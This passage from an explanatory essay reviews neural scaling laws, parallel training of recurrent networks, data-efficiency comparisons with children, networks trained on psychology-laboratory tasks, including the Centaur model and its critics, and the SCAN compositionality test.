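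Their advice to use most of any extra computation for a larger network did not last. For ten times the computation, they recommended a network 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that network size and data should grow at the same rate, by a factor of about 3.2 each. To test this, they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, using the same amount of computation as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks.

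Most of the disagreement came from how the 2020 and 2022 studies counted a network's weights. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed that the 2020 study had left out the weights that represent the vocabulary and positions, which make up a large share of a small network. When they simulated the 2022 results with the same omission and the same small networks, they got something close to the 2020 advice.

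Besiroglu and colleagues found that the 2022 fit also had an error, because its fitting procedure had stopped too early. The published formula implied about 70 training tokens per weight, while the corrected constants give about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the size and data terms should simply be added. Simple addition implies that extra data helps a small network exactly as much as a large one. They found that size and data reinforce each other, so they raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power before adding E. For runs larger than any used in fitting, this change reduced the average prediction error from 5.17 to 0.70 per cent on their own set of models, but only from 2.46 to 2.31 per cent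 on a second set.

The old formula is least accurate for models whose size and training data are badly out of proportion, as they are in many current models. Training on twenty tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but developers often train a small network on far more because small networks take less compute to run. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per weight.

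Nobody has settled why the loss follows such a regular curve. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that both exponents are always about one third, which is close to the refitted values of 0.348 and 0.366. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) instead predicts the data exponent from two measurable properties of the text: how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer, and how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance. If the second account is right, other kinds of data could have different exponents, and it would be risky to apply the figures for text to data such as movement.

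### From loss to abilities

Employers and psychologists don't care about the loss itself. They care whether a network can do a task, and the formula doesn't mention tasks.

A model's loss is related to its abilities, and a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in test scores. The refitted formula puts Gopher's loss at about 2.00 and Chinchilla's at about 1.97, but Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and professional subjects. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities, even if their architectures differ, provided they were trained on the same mix of data. It also finds that the relationship can be hard to predict and that a lower loss does not always bring a better ability. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes forecasting performance on particular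 tasks as an unsolved problem, partly because some abilities show no progress in small models and then appear suddenly in larger ones.

Average loss can also hide a specific weakness that ordinary text seldom exposes, such as the one the Mamba models showed in the phone-book test.

The scaling results therefore give the training premise limited support. At the sizes tested, gradient descent kept finding better predictors of text as networks grew, with no sign of getting stuck. But we can't tell in advance from these results which abilities will come with the better predictions.

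### Why recurrent networks fell behind

All these results concern transformers, although recurrent networks had been the standard choice for sequences. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same text and with the same context of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage as well as transformers did but did worse on later tokens, evidently because they gained less from distant context.

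There are at least two possible reasons. The fixed-size hidden state may have lost the relevant detail, or the networks may never have learned to keep it, because LSTM gates only reduce how much the error signal fades over many steps.

Older recurrent networks were also slow to train. Training chips are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, which suits a transformer but not a network that has to finish step 500 before it can start step 501. With the same chips and time, developers could train a larger transformer on more text, and the scaling laws show how much that helps. State-space models avoided the delay by making the update linear, but this made them worse at tracking state. So for several years nobody really knew how well a large network with the older, nonlinear kind of recurrence would perform.

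### Solving every step at once

Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple found a way to test this in *ParaRNN* (2025). They treat the hidden states of the whole sequence as unknowns in one large system of equations and solve it with Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a guess by solving a linear approximation of the equations.

Suppose, for example, that the hidden state is a single number, the rule is h_t = x_t + 0.1 × h_{t−1}², the inputs are 1, 1 and 1, and h_0 = 0. The successive states are then 1, 1.1 and 1.121.

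ParaRNN starts by guessing 1 for all three states, the value each would have if the previous state were zero. It then applies the rule to all the steps at once, which gives 1, 1.1 and 1.1, so the second and third guesses are each 0.1 below the rule's results. But raising the second state also raises the third. Near the guess, a small change in one state changes the next by 0.2 times as much, so the third state needs a correction of 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.12. The new states are 1, 1.1 and 1.12, and a second round gives 1.121 for the last one.

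The corrections follow a linear rule even though the network itself does not, so a computer can combine them in pairs, as it does for DeltaNet. A sequence of 2,048 tokens takes 11 levels of pairing instead of 2,048 successive steps. Danieli and colleagues needed only three rounds of Newton's method for their networks, and report speeds up to 665 times that of the step-by-step calculation. They warn that other recurrent networks may need more rounds, which could eliminate the speed advantage.

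They also had to simplify the networks. In an ordinary LSTM, each number in the hidden state can affect all the others at the next step, so combining the corrections takes far too much computation. In their versions of the LSTM and the GRU (a similar network with fewer gates), each number directly affects only its own next value, and later layers mix the numbers. They took the rest of the design from a transformer and added a few parts from Mamba.

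Researchers trained a transformer and Mamba2, a newer version of Mamba, at four sizes each. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 9 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among nine equally likely tokens.

| Approximate size (weights) | Training tokens | Transformer | GRU | LSTM | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 10.5 billion | 17.00 | 18.56 | 18.40 | 16.49 |
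| 1 billion | 28.8 billion | 12.90 | 13.20 | 13.11 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 57.7 billion | 10.97 | 10.92 | 10.87 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 138.4 billion | 9.55 | 9.19 | 9.16 | 8.62 |

The recurrent networks performed worse than the transformer at the two smaller sizes and better at the two larger ones. Mamba2 performed best at every size. At the largest size, each training step took about 18 per cent longer for the GRU and about 38 per cent longer for the LSTM than for the transformer, which is a tolerable slowdown.

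This comparison shows that slow training accounted for much of the decline of recurrent networks. I would not read it as a victory over transformers, and nor do Danieli and colleagues, who only wanted to show that classical recurrent networks can compete again. Their seven-billion-weight models were trained on little text by current standards; the small Llama 3 model was trained on about 110 times as many tokens. On MMLU, the four largest models all scored between 23 and 27 per cent, where guessing gives 25. The training texts were also only 2,048 tokens long, so the comparison provides little evidence about very long documents, where a fixed hidden state should be the greatest disadvantage.

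### Training without long chains

ParaRNN calculates faster, but it still passes the error back through the whole sequence. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* criticises it for this, because the training signal can still fade. The paper's method trains the recurrent network on single steps between memories supplied by a transformer, so the error does not have to pass through the whole sequence.

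This lets errors accumulate, because the recurrent network always starts from a correct memory in training but from its own slightly wrong one in use. A short second phase of training, which has to go step by step, therefore runs the network on its own memories and teaches it to bring them back to the transformer's.

The combination worked better than ordinary backpropagation on all five kinds of artificial task in the study, including retrieving an item from a long sequence and copying strings. On a state-tracking task, the recurrent network was worse than its transformer teacher at the training lengths but much better on longer sequences. On simple children's stories, the network's loss fell smoothly as its size increased. But the method could not train ordinary stacks of LSTM layers, and no one has yet shown that it works at the scale of ParaRNN.

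Scaling laws may apply to these architectures as well as to the transformer. In their work on Olmo Hybrid, which combines recurrent and attention layers, Merrill and colleagues fitted the 2022 formula to three architectures, using seven sizes of each. If several architectures improve regularly with scale, the training premise depends less on any one of them.

### A child's words and a model's words

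Children learn to talk from much less language than any of these models was trained on. Hart and Risley (1995), in *Meaningful Differences in the Everyday Experience of Young American Children*, recorded 42 families and estimated that the children heard between about 3 and 11 million words a year, depending on the family. At those rates, a thirteen-year-old has heard about 40 to 140 million words. The sample was small and other studies give different figures, but 100 million is a reasonable round number for the total.

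To compare this with a model's training data, we have to convert tokens to words. The training text of Kaplan and colleagues had 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. At that ratio, Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens are about a trillion words, about as many as 10,000 children together hear by the age of thirteen. The small Llama 3 model was trained on as many words as over 100,000 children hear by that age.

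Making the network larger would not close this gap. For an infinitely large network trained on 100 million words, the refitted formula still gives a loss of about 4.0, which means the typical probability of the correct token is under 2 per cent. This estimate is rough, because the formula was fitted to runs with billions of tokens, and a network can be trained on a small text many times. But it suggests that networks, as currently trained, learn much less from each word than a child does.

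The difference partly overstates the model's inefficiency, because some of its reading teaches it chemistry, case law and several programming languages, which no child learns by thirteen. The child also has sources of information other than language. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them. If each carried one byte per second, a four-year-old with 16,000 waking hours would have received about 115 terabytes through the eyes, compared with about 60 terabytes of text for the small Llama 3 model. The rate of one byte per second is a guess, and much of what the eyes send is repetitive. Vision can't explain the whole difference, because children born blind also learn to talk.

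Children can also act on the world, ask questions and get answers suited to them. They start with a brain shaped by evolution, whereas a network starts from nearly random weights. We do not know how much each of these advantages contributes.

For a performance match, the gap in data efficiency matters mainly where data are scarce. A developer with a trillion words can make do with an inefficient learner, but the same learner may do badly at a skill that few people have written about, or at learning a new job from a week of examples. The gap is stronger evidence against a mechanism match, since the brain seems unlikely to be using the same procedure from the same starting point.

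### A proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that no feasible amount of computation is enough to learn human-like behaviour from data. If that were right, the training premise would be false for behaviour, however good the architectures became.

In one thought experiment, an engineer works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, and she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She must find a program, no longer than some limit, that behaves as a person might. The program only has to beat random guessing by a margin that does not shrink too fast as situations become more complex. A method counts as tractable if its running time grows no faster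 than some fixed power of the length of a situation's description.

The proof connects her task to a problem already known to be hard. In that problem, someone draws examples from an unknown source and must decide whether a short program predicts them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Anyone with the engineer's learning method could solve this problem by running the method and testing the resulting program on new examples. If the program did noticeably better than chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second.

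A fast method of learning would therefore solve the hard problem quickly. An earlier result in complexity theory implies that it would also give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most experts believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that systems built by learning in the near future can at best be decoys that look human-like.

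*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the source of the examples. The theorem shows that no fast method works for every possible source, including sources designed to hide their pattern. But human behaviour comes from bodies and brains with a particular history, and it may have a structure that makes it much easier to learn. Deciding which sources count would require a precise definition of "human-like", which the proof does not have.

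Guerzhoy also points out that real learning systems have inductive biases, which are tendencies to prefer some patterns over others before seeing any data. A bias that suits human behaviour could make learning feasible even if the general problem is intractable. Children presumably benefit from such a bias.

I find the objection about the source convincing. The proof doesn't depend on the examples coming from people. The same reasoning would hold if "what a person does" were replaced with "whether the picture shows a cat", yet networks do learn to recognise cats. They can because the theorem concerns the worst case, and pictures of cats are not the worst case. The theorem alone therefore can't establish that human behaviour is the worst case.

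Nobody has identified the structure that would make human behaviour easy to learn, so its learnability is also unproven. The scaling laws don't fill this gap, because they describe how loss falls on a given kind of text, whereas the theorem concerns how the resources needed for learning grow as situations get more complex. The question has to be settled by examining particular abilities and checking whether trained networks reproduce what people do in situations absent from the training data.

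## Networks trained on psychology-laboratory tasks

Researchers can examine particular abilities with the tasks psychologists already use to measure them. These tasks are short and standardised, and can be simplified enough for a network to attempt them. Some researchers train a network to give correct answers, which helps to show whether it can match human performance. To help find out whether a network can match human behaviour, others train it to give the answers people actually gave, including their mistakes.

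### Twenty tasks in one network

In 2019 a group of neuroscientists, most of them at New York University, reported training a single recurrent network on 20 tasks, most of which laboratories give to monkeys and other animals. In the Go task, the animal looks at a central point while a stimulus appears somewhere around it, then looks towards the stimulus once the central point disappears. In the Anti task, it looks the opposite way. Delayed versions add a pause after the stimulus disappears, so the animal has to remember the direction. Other tasks require the animal to choose the stronger of two stimuli, or to respond according to whether two successive stimuli match.

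The network had 256 recurrent units. One input indicated whether the central point was on. Two rings, with 32 inputs each, represented the direction and strength of the stimuli in two channels, such as motion and colour. Twenty rule inputs identified the task, and exactly one was on in each trial. A ring of 32 output units gave the direction of the response, and one more output indicated whether the network was still holding its gaze.

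The researchers mixed all 20 tasks at random during training and adjusted every weight to bring the output closer to the correct one. A trial counted as correct if the network held its gaze until the signal and then responded within 36 degrees of the right direction. A random direction would fall within that range one time in five. The trained network did well on every task. Like animals, it was more accurate when the stimuli differed more or lasted longer. It could hold information for up to five seconds, although the activity of a single unit fades in about a tenth of a second.

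Unlike Spaun, a brain model assembled from separate parts, the network had no built-in division of labour. To find out whether one had developed anyway, the researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied with the stimulus in each task. If a unit's activity for four stimulus directions is 0, 2, 0 and 2 in one task, and 1, 1, 1 and 1 in another, the variance is 1 in the first task and 0 in the second. The unit therefore carries information about the stimulus only in the first task. The researchers then grouped units whose variances followed similar patterns across the 20 tasks, and found about 15 clusters.

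They then disabled one cluster at a time by setting its units' outgoing weights to zero. One cluster was specialised for the Anti tasks, and two others for decisions, one for each channel. In one pair of tasks, both stimuli appear in both channels and the rule determines which channel counts. For these tasks, the network had one group of units for each channel and a third for the decision itself. Disabling the group for channel one made the network fail the task that depends on that channel but left its performance on the other decision tasks unchanged, while disabling the decision group made it worse at all the decision tasks. Each rule input selected the relevant channel by suppressing the group for the other one.

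Not every network developed such clusters. The researchers trained 256 networks, one for each combination of four versions of the units' function f, two recurrent designs, two ways of choosing the starting weights and sixteen settings of the penalties on large weights and high activity. Among the networks that learned every task, the number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30, the lowest and highest numbers the method allowed. The choice of f affected this number most. More than 80 per cent of the networks whose units' activity could rise without limit had over five clusters, while about 80 per cent of those whose units' activity levelled off at a maximum had only two.

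In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo later found that the method had missed some of the structure. Suppose a network has to store two quantities, a and b. It can keep a in one unit and b in another, or a + b in one and a − b in the other. Both arrangements store the same information and keep the two quantities separate, but examining one unit at a time reveals only the first. Networks whose units can't go below zero tend to use the first arrangement. In networks whose units range from −1 to 1, Driscoll and colleagues found similar clusters, but spread across many units. Searching a network or a brain for modules one unit at a time could therefore miss them.

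### Adding and subtracting tasks

A network with separate machinery for "opposite direction" and "remember" might be able to combine the two. The delayed Anti task is the Anti task with a memory step, and the memory step is also the difference between delayed Go and Go. The New York group therefore set the rule inputs for Anti and delayed Go to 1 and the one for Go to −1:

delayed Anti = Anti + (delayed Go − Go)

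With this input the network did the delayed Anti task well, although it had never received more than one rule input at a time in training. This is a weaker test than a new task would be, because the network had already practised delayed Anti under that task's own rule input. It failed with several other combinations of rule inputs. The same arithmetic worked for a set of decision tasks but not for the matching tasks, so the network had learned only some of the relationships between tasks. Language poses harder tests of such recombination, an ability that critics say networks lack.

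Driscoll and colleagues used 15 similar tasks to work out what these components consist of. Their explanation depends on fixed points, which are states that a network stays in as long as its input doesn't change. For example, a network with a single unit might follow the rule h_t = f(0.5 × h_{t−1} + x_t) and receive a constant input of 4. Starting from 0, its hidden state goes to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 and approaches 8, which is a fixed point because 0.5 × 8 + 4 = 8. If the input changes to 2, the fixed point moves to 4.

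A larger network can have many fixed points. The networks stored a direction using a ring of fixed points, with a place on the ring for each direction. When the stimulus disappeared, the hidden state settled at the corresponding place and stayed there until the signal to respond. That signal changed the input, which tilted the ring so that the stored direction affected the output.

Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable patterns dynamical motifs. To test whether two tasks used the same motif, they changed the rule input from one task's to the other's in 20 small steps and tracked the fixed points. Several tasks that require memory of a direction used the same ring of fixed points, which moved smoothly from one step to the next. For two tasks with little in common, the relevant fixed point jumped to a different place. Networks nearly ten times as large also shared motifs, so the sharing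 was not due to a shortage of units.

The motifs made new tasks easier to learn. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network of 256 units on other tasks, then froze its 65,536 recurrent weights and trained only the 256 weights of a new rule input for a delayed Anti task. Earlier training on just two tasks, one with an opposite response and one with a memory period, helped about as much as training on all the other tasks. When the earlier training didn't include the opposite response, learning was slower and less reliable. The method also worked less well for two matching tasks with motifs that no other task used.

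*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) reports a similar division in 20 networks, each trained on five tasks about choosing between goods. Activity largely overlapped across four of the tasks but followed a nearly separate pattern in the fifth, which requires memory and in which timing matters.

These experiments give some support to the premise that networks can be joined, because parts with different functions developed inside one network and worked together. However, those parts were trained together from the start, so the experiments don't address the hardest problem in joining existing networks.

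### Following written instructions

An arbitrary rule input carries no information about a task the network has not practised. People often do a new task correctly at the first attempt because someone explains it. In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, Riveland and Pouget (2024) replaced the rule inputs with written instructions. They used 50 tasks similar to the earlier ones and wrote 20 instructions for each, 15 of them for training. A pretrained language model converted each instruction into numbers, and the recurrent network received a 64-number summary of them. The researchers trained each network on 45 tasks and tested it on the other five.

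| What identified the task | Correct at first attempt on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| An arbitrary signal | 39% |
| Instructions read by GPT-2 | 57% |
| A count of the words in the instructions | 64% |
| Instructions read by a larger GPT-2 | 68% |
| Instructions read by SBERT | 79% |
| Instructions read by a larger SBERT | 83% |
| A hand-coded description of the task's components | 88% |

Although the signal for an unseen task is meaningless, the first figure is still 39 per cent because all the tasks share some requirements, such as not responding too early. GPT-2 is an early language model that learned only to predict the next word. SBERT had extra training on how the meanings of sentences relate, and this training helped more than size did. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, so its poor results are weak evidence of how the language models of 2026 would perform.

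The best networks did use the meaning of the instructions, since they lost more accuracy than the weaker networks when Riveland and Pouget swapped in the instruction for a different task. When the researchers withheld four to six closely related tasks from training at once, the two SBERT versions fell to 71 and 72 per cent, about the same as the hand-coded description. Much of the earlier success therefore depended on having trained with tasks closely related to the new one. The study compares the networks only with one another, so these scores do not show that they match human performance.

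In another result that bears on the joining premise, language connected two networks better than internal numbers did. The researchers trained one network to describe a task in words after working it out from feedback alone, then gave the description to a second network with the same architecture. The second network got 93 per cent of trials right on average if it had been trained on all the tasks. When it received the first network's 64 internal numbers instead, it got only 31 per cent right, because the two networks had different weights and the same numbers represented different things in each.

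### Predicting what people choose

People often choose badly, and a network trained only to choose correctly will not reproduce that. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur to predict people's actual choices across a wide range of experiments. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's language model with 70 billion weights. They kept these weights fixed and trained roughly 100 million additional ones, about 0.15 per cent as many.

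Centaur's training data, Psych-101, describe 160 psychology experiments in plain text, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. Each transcript contains the instructions and everything that one participant did. In a typical experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees what each choice pays. Centaur processes the choices and payments so far and gives a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusted the model based only on its errors in predicting the person's responses, and took about five days on a single chip.

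Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with plain Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, mostly small mathematical models that psychologists designed for particular kinds of experiment. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table converts their published losses into the typical probability that each model assigned to what the person did.

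| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | (none) |

In the first test, on new participants, Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. In the second, the story in one task was about magic carpets instead of spaceships and treasure. In the third, participants chose among three options, whereas similar tasks in Psych-101 had two options or more than three. The specialised model was easy to beat in this third test because the researchers had fitted it to a task with two options. It did only slightly better than random guessing, which would be right 33 per cent of the time.

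The last test is the most ambitious, because Psych-101 contained no experiments on logical reasoning. Centaur improved on Llama, but its typical probability was only 19 per cent. The questions came from a law-school admission test, which normally has five options per question. If the experiment kept that format, giving every option an equal probability of 20 per cent would have done slightly better.

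In all these tests, Centaur could see what the person had done up to that point. Binz and colleagues also ran it on three tasks in which it saw its own earlier choices instead. In a two-option task it earned 54.1 points on average, close to the human average of 52.8, and it explored uncertain options about as much as people did. In another task, some simulated participants planned ahead and others repeated choices that had been rewarded, as people do. In a set of economic games, Centaur predicted the moves of human players 64 per cent of the time but those of an artificial player only 35 per cent. People also predict human players better. At least two of the three tasks had versions in Psych-101, so these results are not evidence about new tasks.

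People tend to take longer to respond when a choice is more uncertain, and Centaur's uncertainty also helped to predict their response times. A statistical model of nearly four million response times accounted for 87 per cent of the variation when it used Centaur's uncertainty, 75 per cent when it used Llama's and 77 per cent when it used that of the specialised models. These figures include differences that the statistical model estimates separately, such as those between people, so Centaur's uncertainty accounts for only part of the 87 per cent.

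### What Centaur's critics tested

*Centaur: A Model Without a Theory* calls Psych-101 a valuable resource but objects that the tests of Centaur were not severe enough. It argues that the model lacks the most basic limits of human thinking, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways when someone changes an experiment or gives it absurd instructions.

According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues tested the public version of Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed greatly from people's. O'Grady (2025), in *Science*, mentions critics who found that it recalls more digits than people can and responds with superhuman speed. Most people can repeat only about seven digits, but Centaur is a transformer, and nothing in its architecture imposes a similar limit.

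Binz and colleagues used Centaur's uncertainty to predict how long people had taken to respond in ordinary experiments. The critics considered the reaction times that Centaur itself gave, so their criticism does not contradict Binz and colleagues' result.

Researchers in Zhejiang, China, raised a different worry, that Centaur may not be following the instructions at all. They report that it does not reliably follow rewritten or misleading instructions. *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*, in The Brighter Side of News, explains that people's answers contain patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices, which a model can exploit without understanding the task.

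Patterns such as repetition can help predict people's choices even without the task instructions. If someone repeats the previous choice 80 per cent of the time, a rule that always gives repetition a probability of 0.8 would assign that person's choices a geometric mean probability of 0.8^0.8 × 0.2^0.2, or about 61 per cent. Centaur's average for new people was 64 per cent. That average covers many kinds of experiment, so the comparison doesn't show that Centaur used such a rule, but it does suggest that a good score is weak evidence of understanding.

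Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the Zhejiang findings but received no response before publishing its article. Their original paper contains a partial answer. Centaur earned as much as people did when it played alone, which a model that only continued a participant's habits probably would not have done. That test doesn't address the objection about memory, and the critics tested situations that the original tests did not cover.

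*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour, but that even perfect predictions would not make it a model of cognition. The same method, it argues, could probably fit any behaviour with some statistical regularity, human or not. The result with the artificial player does not rule out this flexibility, because it concerns Centaur after training on human choices. The same network might have learned to imitate the artificial player from a different training set. If an architecture can fit almost any behaviour, a close match between the trained model and people is weak evidence about how people think.

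I think the evidence supports a behaviour match for choices in the kinds of experiment that Psych-101 covers, and in modestly changed versions of them, but not for human thinking in general.

### Networks of a few units

Centaur's predictions can still help researchers find an explanation that people can understand. In one experiment that Binz and colleagues examined, people compared two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe how people chose. In its description, people counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert's rating only to break ties.

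This rule fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but not as well as Centaur. On a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, the rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. The researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well, and noticed that people sometimes followed a more reliable expert even when there was no tie. They replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which scored 71.7. This short formula fitted the choices as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion weights, though only for this one experiment.

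Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted a separate recurrent network with very few units to each animal or person in each task. In one task, a monkey chose repeatedly between two options, one rewarded 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the two percentages swapped without warning.

Networks with two units best predicted the monkeys' choices, and networks with four units best predicted the choices of mice in the most complicated animal task. Across the animal tasks, the small networks outperformed more than 30 cognitive models at predicting choices. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, compared with 2 to 10 parameters in a typical cognitive model, so it could easily have fitted noise in the data. To rule this out, Ji-An and colleagues always tested the networks on trials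 kept out of training.

However, the small networks outperformed the cognitive models only when trained on at least 500 to 3,000 trials from one individual, and the people in these datasets had completed only 150 to 200 each. The researchers therefore trained a large network on everyone's data and used it to train a small one for each person. On three human tasks, networks of 5 to 20 units gave the best predictions.

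A network with one unit is small enough for researchers to interpret as a strategy. Its state is equivalent to a single number, the preference L = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. At p = 0.8, L is ln 4, or about 1.39, and at p = 0.5 it is 0. The researchers plotted how L changed after each kind of outcome. After an unrewarded choice, an animal that simply learns from rewards should move towards indifference, L = 0, while an animal that knows one option is always the better one should move towards the option it didn't choose. The network fitted to one of the monkeys moved towards indifference.

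The networks also revealed learning patterns that none of the cognitive models contained. After an unrewarded choice, the two-unit network's value for the chosen option drifted towards its value for the other option instead of towards zero. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to an ordinary reward-learning model, the model did almost as well as the network.

Most of these networks learned to imitate behaviour, but the researchers also trained a network to earn as much reward as possible in one of the animal tasks. This training produced a strategy that was close to optimal but differed from the animals'.

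The numbers of units are small partly because the tasks are simple. Ji-An and colleagues say that small numbers are to be expected when a task has only two options and one situation in which to choose. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) cites evidence that people retain more than a few running averages even in reward tasks. For example, a single past event or the range of rewards a person has seen can have a disproportionate effect on a choice.

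### Laboratory tasks and ordinary thinking

The tasks in this research leave out most of what makes ordinary thinking difficult. According to *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025), in the 15 tasks that Driscoll and colleagues used, the network receives a rule input, four noisy numbers for the stimuli and one for the central point, and it returns three numbers. Before noise is added, the inputs stay constant within each phase of a trial. The experimenter has already decided what counts as a stimulus, when the task starts and which responses are possible.

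Someone planning a meal for six guests has to work out alone that a guest's allergy matters, which recipes are worth considering, how to change the plan when a shop is closed, and when the plan is good enough. A network could have all the motifs for remembering, comparing and choosing, and still be unable to organise them over an afternoon of planning.

Psych-101 is broader, but its participants made only about 178 choices each on average. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the data mostly cover learning and decision-making, come mainly from rich Western societies, and exclude experiments that cannot be put into words. The data therefore contain little about perception and movement, and the researchers have not yet extended them to areas such as social psychology.

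### Different mechanisms behind the same choices

Even perfect prediction of an animal's choices would not show that a network uses the same mechanism as the animal. Suppose pressing one of two levers is always rewarded and pressing the other never is, and the levers occasionally swap roles. One animal habitually repeats a choice that was rewarded and changes after one that was not. Another works out which lever is currently rewarded and presses it. The two animals make identical choices after every possible sequence of results, so no amount of ordinary data can tell them apart. If an experimenter could make both understand, just after a reward, that the levers had swapped, the animal with the habit would press the same lever again, and the other would change.

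*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) finds the same problem in the argument for Centaur, which treats the model's reproduction of human behaviour as a sign that it works like the mind. Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's internal activations during a decision task to predict brain scans of 94 people who had done the same task, and these predictions were better than those from Llama's activations. For people reading sentences, the improvement over Llama was tiny, and only just statistically significant when the researchers combined all the layers. Such predictions show that the model and the brain contain related information, but the two may process it differently.

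The New York group's comparison with monkeys is more revealing, because it concerns how units divide their work between two tasks. For each unit, the researchers calculated

(A − B) / (A + B)

where A and B are the variances of its activity in the two tasks. A unit that responds to the stimulus in only the first task scores 1, and one with variances of 3 and 1 scores 0.5. When a network had practised all its tasks together, its units piled up around −1, 0 and 1. When it had learned them one after another, with a method that protects the weights important for earlier tasks, most of its units were near 0. Recordings from a region at the front of monkeys' brains also had a single broad peak, like the network that had learned the tasks in sequence.

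This suggests that the order of learning affects how a brain divides its work, as it does in these networks. But the comparison covers only one measure for one pair of tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that their training procedure has no biological validation. A more demanding test would disable corresponding groups of cells in the monkey and units in the network, then check whether both make the same errors.

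## Abilities said to be missing and the changes made to supply them

The modification premise is that familiar kinds of changes will supply what plain networks lack even at scale. It can be tested because critics wrote down in advance what they expected to be missing. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* collects such arguments, the latest from 2019.

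Two of the arguments concern learning. Intelligence may depend on innate knowledge that engineers can't yet build in, and training a network to human level may take more data than anyone can gather. Other arguments concern abilities that networks are said to lack: causal models of the world, compositionality (combining familiar parts in new ways), abstract rules, hierarchical structure such as that of language, transfer from one task to another, and common sense. A few are based on history, such as the fact that earlier researchers wrongly predicted that the methods of their day would be enough.

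AI Impacts takes no position on how strong the arguments are. It also sets a very high standard, under which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A sound argument that machines can't meet that standard might not rule out their doing most cognitive tasks.

### A new verb in a familiar sentence

A child who has just learned to skip can also skip twice or skip backwards. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack this ability. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into a test called SCAN, in which a network reads a command and produces a series of actions:

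jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

LTURN is a left turn, and "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting. The language has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs, with and without attention. When they trained on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the remaining commands right. Training on only 4 per cent of the commands still gave about 93 per cent accuracy. The networks could therefore recombine much of what they had learned.

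Neural networks trained to carry out commands have failed when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. In one experiment, the networks learned "jump" only on its own, but learned "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. The best network got 1.2 per cent of the new combinations with "jump" right. In another, the networks trained on commands that required up to 22 actions and were tested on commands that required more. The best score was 20.8 per cent.

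Some of the errors were very unlike a person's. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks were not extracting rules, such as that "x twice" means doing x and then x again. The best network on the "jump" test reached 88.4 per cent accuracy once its training included 32 combinations with "jump". It could therefore learn the pattern, but it needed many more examples than a person would.

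Much of the failure on the length test may come from an unfamiliar phrase rather than from length. "Jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions (four turns and four jumps, three times over), too many for any command containing it to appear in the training set. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) estimates that about 80 per cent of the test commands contain a phrase of this form. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found in *Jump to better conclusions* that models that do well on SCAN do not necessarily do well at the reverse task of turning actions back into commands.

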